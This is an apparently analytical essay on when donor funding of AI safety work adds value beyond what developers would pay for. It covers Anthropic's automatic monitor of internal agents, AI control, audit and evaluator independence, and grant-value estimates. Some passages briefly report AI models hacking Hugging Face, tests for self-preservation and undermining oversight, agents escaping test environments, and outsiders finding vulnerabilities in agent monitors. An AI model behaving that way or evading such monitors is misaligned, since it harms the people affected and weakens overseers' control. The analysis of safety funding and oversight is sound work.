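Delaney and colleagues found no developer papers on controlling untrusted AIs, but they expected developers to adopt the approach if outsiders showed that it worked. Two years later, Anthropic was using something similar. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000, or about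 one in 47,000. Another system reviews completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of them to people.

Donors may deserve some of the credit. They have long funded Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving calls a pioneer of AI control. Coefficient Giving recently committed more than $70 million to Redwood over two years. But a company with 30,000 agents on its systems would probably have needed a monitor anyway, at least to stop them from deleting files by mistake.

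It is hard to tell how much of this monitoring is a response to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's August figures have no earlier month to compare them with, and its sample week for computing power, July 13 to 20, came too soon after the attack to show much of a response. Other changes are easier to date. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. In September OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and disclosed six cases. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices and report incidents, and to give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

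These changes fit the argument that visible incidents prompt more safety work, but pauses and reports don't show how much money or how many staff moved to security. Pauses could still greatly affect what developers will buy. According to Anthropic's draft prospectus, new models drive customer usage and revenue. In the later public version, the company disclosed that security concerns had delayed the training of a powerful new model.

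Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $630 million a week. If a new model would raise that by 5%, each week of delay in releasing it would cost Anthropic about $31 million in sales. A better monitor that ended the delay one day sooner would be worth over $4 million in revenue, so if the monitor cost $1 million, Anthropic wouldn't need a donor to pay for it.

A donor's estimate of *p* can therefore go out of date within months, and a proposal that deserved funding may no longer deserve it. For a monitoring tool with the earlier values of *v* = 10, *r* = 0.6 and *u* = −0.5, a grant does about 8 units of good per dollar if *p* is 0.3. If an incident raises *p* to 0.8, that falls to 4.8, slightly less than the donor's other grants if those do 5.

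A law can create demand for safety work even when the work brings a developer no extra sales. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so auditors and vendors of testing tools can expect repeat business from the developers it covers. California's auditor registry should make it easier for developers to find auditors. Work on a testing method that takes two years to develop would have to start well before the first audit fees arrive, so it may be a good use for a grant. But investors also know that the audits start in 2028, and they might pay for the method without a donor's help.

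A legal duty creates demand only for what the law requires. If an audit standard covers biological weapons but not scheming, developers have no legal reason to buy better tests for scheming. They may also choose the cheapest audit that satisfies the law, even if it is unlikely to find many problems.

Demand created by laws can spread to other work or disappear. Delaney and colleagues write that interest in unlearning grew out of privacy rules such as Europe's right to erasure, and that researchers then adapted the idea to remove dangerous knowledge about biology from AI models. They also cite President Biden's order that developers share safety test results with the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A vendor whose sales depended on it would have needed to give developers another reason to buy.

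### Whether interpretability is commercially useful

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn the numbers inside a model into concepts that people can understand. In one study that Delaney and colleagues describe, researchers found where a medium-sized language model stored ideas such as deception and unsafe code. They could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening some of those ideas.

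People who expect firms to pay for alignment and interpretability think the most valuable AI products will be agents that do office work. A company won't want an agent that leaks personal data, fakes the results of a software test or, worse, schemes against the company. Developers have spent much less on these problems than on raw performance, so cheap improvements may remain. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand.

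Sceptics reply that a developer would earn more by making its models faster, cheaper or more capable than by making them easier to understand. A business may say it wants a model it can understand, but be satisfied with a reliable one and a clear record of what the model did. Delaney and colleagues doubted that most customers would notice progress in interpretability. They thought the work could help developers recruit researchers and design better models, but the benefit to model design is hard to predict. Developers might even worry that better tools would encourage governments to demand explanations of every decision.

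People disagree partly because they group different kinds of work under one name. A tool that shows why an agent keeps making mistakes in a customer's accounts has an obvious buyer. A method for checking whether a future model has hidden goals protects many people who will never pay for it, and the developer may not know whether it works until much later. A donor should expect a higher *p* for the first kind of work.

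Which safety work firms pay for also depends heavily on Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers in the 2024 survey. Delaney and colleagues suggested that its history and values might explain this better than commercial incentives do. Suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of funding a given project, two other developers each have a 10% chance, and all three decide independently. The chance that at least one funds it is then about 60%. Without Anthropic it falls to 19%, so a crowded area could become neglected if Anthropic alone changed its plans.

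Governments and universities also do some of this work. Interpretability suits universities because researchers can often study it without the largest models. AI Forge, a programme of two US government research agencies, funds university projects in interpretability and related areas through one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

### Six tasks compared

For a typical new project in late 2026, the table gives a rough judgement of how likely it is that a firm would fund equivalent work within a year or two. High means above about 70%, middling means about 30% to 70%, and low means below about 30%.

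| Task | Who gains | Who pays now | Chance of firm funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Developers and their customers | Developers | High |
| Jailbreak resistance | Developers, companies that use their models, and possible victims of misuse | Developers and companies that use their models | High |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | The public, governments, and developers that must show a model is safe | Developers, governments and donors | Middling, and higher where a law requires them |
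| Interpretability | Researchers and, indirectly, developers | Developers (especially Anthropic), governments and donors | Middling |
| Theoretical alignment | Potentially everyone, but no developer in particular | Mostly donors, with some government and company money | Low |
| Treaty verification | Governments, the public, and developers that want rivals to slow down too | Mostly donors | Low |

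Each rating covers a whole task, and projects within it may differ. For example, developers will probably pay for a filter that stops the most common jailbreaks, but they may not pay to test a rare attack that works only on another company's freely downloadable model.

Donors have given more to evaluations of dangerous capabilities than the commercial prospects of this work might suggest. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) repeats a figure from an online analysis that 68% of Open Philanthropy's recorded technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. The recorded grants totaled only $28 million, so the analysis probably missed some. Coefficient Giving has since renewed its support for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Delaney and colleagues thought that donors and governments should support evaluations however much developers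 spend, because developers and the auditors they pay have reasons to make tests easy to pass. A high *p* for evaluations may therefore come with a low *r*, the share of the value that the firm's version delivers.

Firms are unlikely to fund theoretical alignment research, so critics of safety grants exempt it from their argument. That doesn't make the research promising, though. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once a leading supporter of mathematical work on the nature of agents, has moved away from it because it doubts that the work will produce significant results in time. Governments can also be important funders. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

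Treaty verification is the hardest to rate, because some developers now say they want what it would make possible. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic supports having the option of a verifiable pause in frontier development. thezvi reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A company in that position would benefit from a reliable way to check on its rivals. But its rivals would benefit too, whether or not they helped to pay, so each developer has a reason to let others pay.

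Donors are still paying for early work. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, lists verification as an area of interest. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for meetings of leading scientists from around the world. Those meetings might help countries reach an agreement, but they don't develop the technology to check compliance.

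The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large safety donor, is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier developers. The inspections would look for security problems such as leaks and AI agents escaping from test environments. The fund pays nothing if no inspection takes place. But after the attack on Hugging Face, developers may have their own reasons to inspect one another, so the prize could reward them for inspections they would have done anyway. Developers have less reason to pay for methods of checking whether a foreign government is hiding a data centre.

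## Whether work paid for by firms is as useful as work paid for by donors

How much a grant adds depends partly on *r*, the value of a firm's own version of a task divided by the value of the grant-funded version. Evidence from genetics, pollution control and medicine suggests how much secrecy and payment by the firm can lower *r*. But developers have better access to models and data than most grantees, so *r* can be above 1 for some tasks.

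### What secrecy costs

The human genome is an unusually good case for comparing open and restricted work. The Human Genome Project, a public effort, began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post each new sequence online within 24 hours. Celera, a private firm, started in 1999 and released a draft genome in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but companies that wanted to sell anything based on it had to negotiate a licence. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project also sequenced that gene, and by 2003 the project had sequenced them all.

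Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the 1,682 genes that Celera's restrictions covered. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Part of the gap existed from the start, because the public project had sequenced genes with known medical value first. To account for this, Williams followed each gene over time and found that research on it increased once the restrictions ended. She also compared Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with those it sequenced in 2003. How much scientists had written about a gene before 2001 didn't predict in which of those years it was sequenced, so the extra year of restriction was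 close to random. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

If the whole value of a safety project came from what others built on it, a loss of this size would put *r* between 0.7 and 0.8. The loss could be larger in AI, because a developer can keep a safety method secret indefinitely, whereas Celera published its data and restricted it for two years at most. The loss could be smaller for a finished product such as a jailbreak filter, because other researchers may not need it and attackers would like to study it.

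AI developers are also publishing less of their research, and Strauss and colleagues note that academics who work with them often need the company's approval to publish. Even published safety claims can be hard to check. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it also relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not made public. Anthropic had shared some of that evidence with METR, but other researchers couldn't examine it.

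Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have served society better than Celera's restrictions. A donor could similarly pay a developer to release a tool it has already built. Suppose the jailbreak tool cost $1 million to build and would produce 10 million units of good if everyone could use it, but produces 60% of that while it stays secret. Releasing it adds 4 million units. If the developer agrees to release it for $200,000, the donor gets 20 units per dollar, compared with 5.45 for building the tool in the earlier middle case. But the developer might have released it anyway, or might start withholding tools so that donors will pay for them.

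### Auditors who depend on the firms they check

The worry about safety tests paid for by firms is that the results may be wrong. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that requires its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules already limited how long an auditor could work for one plant, and auditors could lose their certification for cheating. Even so, auditors and people at the plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than honest measurements would have cost.

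Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system, which made four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements.
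- An independent agency repeated a random sample of the readings, and auditors knew that the chance of a check was 20%.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. The new system made these false reports 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

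Because all four changes were made at the same time, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. A donor who funds an AI evaluation changes only who pays. The developer may still choose the evaluator, and the results may go unchecked.

Medical research shows a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that its product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would.

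Sponsorship of these studies wasn't random, and companies may mostly pay for trials of products they already expect to work. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies, which the choice of products wouldn't explain. Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

Results may favour a firm less often when other funders share the cost. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. Trials were again not randomly assigned to funders, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

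Standard checks for poor methods don't explain the bias that Lundh and colleagues found. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment). A donor therefore can't assume that a technically careful evaluation by a developer is also impartial.

A misleading test can be worse than none if it persuades people to trust a dangerous model. In that case *r* is negative, and replacing the developer's test is worth more than creating one where none existed. With *v* = 10, *p* = 0.7, *u* = −0.5 and *r* = −0.2, a grant does about 11 units of good per dollar. But if the developer still runs its own test and advertises the result, the grant hasn't replaced that test, and the donor can't count the benefit of replacing it.

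### Who pays AI evaluators

METR has one of the clearest policies on payment. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free access to those developers' models. Donors have been willing to replace the money it turns down. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

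Developers can still influence organizations that refuse their money. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR had received sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

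Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. The arrangement also fits badly with Anthropic's own criteria. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, these include holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially. Accenture may not need the evaluation fee, but like the auditors in Gujarat, it could lose future business.

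METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more independent than SecureBio's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, equipment and near-employee access at Anthropic. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object to a redaction in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A nonprofit with its own money may still be unable to report what it finds, so donors have reason to ask about publication rights as well as payment.

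OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of employee-level access. The projects are short (Apollo will have six people there for four months), the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

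Under METR's policy, donors rather than OpenAI pay for its part of the work. To thezvi, Goodfire's work looks much like contract work, because the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. There is no settled way to fund embedded evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model".

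Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Both developers still choose their evaluators. Donors could come closer to the Gujarat system by paying into a common fund that assigned evaluators to developers and paid a second team to repeat some of the tests. The fund would need developers to accept evaluators they hadn't chosen, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

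### What a few months are worth

Drug companies reportedly paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year for its database, even though they knew the public project would release the same sequences within two years. Celera's founder, Craig Venter, said they "didn't want to wait for it."

Delay can also do lasting damage when other people would have built on the work. Williams found that scientists soon published about as many papers a year on the genes released in 2003 as on those released in 2002, but accumulated knowledge about the 2003 genes didn't catch up. Her results are consistent with each extra year of restriction causing the permanent loss of a year's research.

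The cost of delay for a safety tool depends on when the tool is most useful. Suppose it would last three years, and the developer's version would be identical but arrive six months late. The table uses the earlier figures of *v* = 10, *p* = 0.9 and *u* = −0.5:

| Usefulness of the tool over the three years | Value lost to the delay | *r* | Net value per grant dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 6% | 0.94 | 1.08 |
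| Stays constant | 17% | 0.83 | 2.05 |
| Halves every year | 33% | 0.67 | 3.56 |

A set of jailbreaks that work on today's models may soon be out of date, so a donor gains more from having it early. A monitor for much more capable agents may matter most in its third year, when the developer's version would be ready. The last figure is still below the 5 units per dollar that the donor's other grants were assumed to achieve, so speed alone wouldn't justify the grant when a developer is this likely to do the work anyway.

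Firms are also sometimes faster. Celera was founded in 1998 with a plan to sequence the genome within three years. The public project then moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. Williams's estimate takes Celera's entry as given, so it doesn't show that the genome would have been more useful without Celera. Earlier sequencing may have been worth more than the research that the restrictions prevented.

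### Visible behaviour and underlying safety

A firm may also want slightly different results from a donor. In Gujarat, the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit, and those plants made the largest cuts once auditors reported more honestly. AI developers similarly have the most to gain from fixing problems that customers, journalists or regulators will notice. A model that gives polite answers and passes well-known tests is easy to sell, whether or not it would behave well in untested situations.

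Strauss and colleagues cite research suggesting that work on alignment has overlooked side effects such as flattery and worse answers. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues more generally that developers tend to prefer solutions that help them financially, and may overestimate their ability to reduce risks. The fund raises money for independent researchers, so it has an interest in the argument. Its examples of areas developers neglect look dated, since they include robustness to hostile inputs, which was one of the developers' most common subjects in the 2024 survey.

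Developers do some work on less visible problems. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). They looked for self-preservation, flattery, misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. Anthropic reported concerning behaviour in two OpenAI models, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well at resisting jailbreaks. A company has more reason to publish a rival's faults than its own, but Apollo's project at OpenAI will look for similar problems in OpenAI's own training, including whether it rewarded models for working against their developer and whether monitoring would detect them.

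Nothing here measures how much developers favour visible behaviour, so a donor has to judge each project separately. The donor can ask how the developer would know that its own version of the work had succeeded. If the developer would judge by customer complaints or scores on a public test, it may stop work while the underlying problem remains.

Outsiders can help by writing tests that the developer hasn't seen. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, a research institute that develops methods for checking AI systems. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model went into a secure part of Google's hardware after both sides had approved the code that would run there. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. This kept the model secret from AVERI and the questions secret from Google, so Google couldn't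 train the model to pass them.

### When the firm's version is better

Developers can study unreleased models, run experiments that few nonprofits could afford, and see how millions of people use their products. Strauss and colleagues list some of the data that only developers have, including records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and the material used to shape a model's behaviour. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it depended on OpenAI for access to the model's raw reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

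Other researchers also cite companies' work more than universities'. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, generative AI papers from companies received an average of about 78 citations, compared with 22 for those from universities. Citations are a poor measure of how much a paper reduces risk, and the figures cover all generative AI research, not just safety. Still, the figures are evidence against the assumption that work done for profit is less useful to others.

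For a system that monitors a developer's own agents, the developer's version might easily be one and a half times as good as an outsider's. With *r* = 1.5, *p* = 0.7, *v* = 10 and *u* = −0.5, the net value of a grant is −0.85 units per dollar, because the grant replaces a better monitor with a worse one. A sensible developer would usually turn down the worse monitor and keep its own, so *p* should be lower when *r* is this high. Replacement is more likely if the developer's managers can't tell which monitor is better, or if a regulator accepts the free one as sufficient.

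Outsiders can find faults even where developers build the better system. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had also found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's equivalent after three weeks. Both developers had strong reasons to make their monitors work, and the outside effort was tiny compared with their own budgets. A grant for this kind of testing adds to the developer's work without replacing it.

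Donor-funded work still requires the developer's cooperation. METR's staff at Anthropic can't see customer data or model architecture, though Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. A donor who wants to fund research on how chatbots affect their users would first have to get access to the developer's data, because without it the grantee's work may be much less useful than what the developer could produce.
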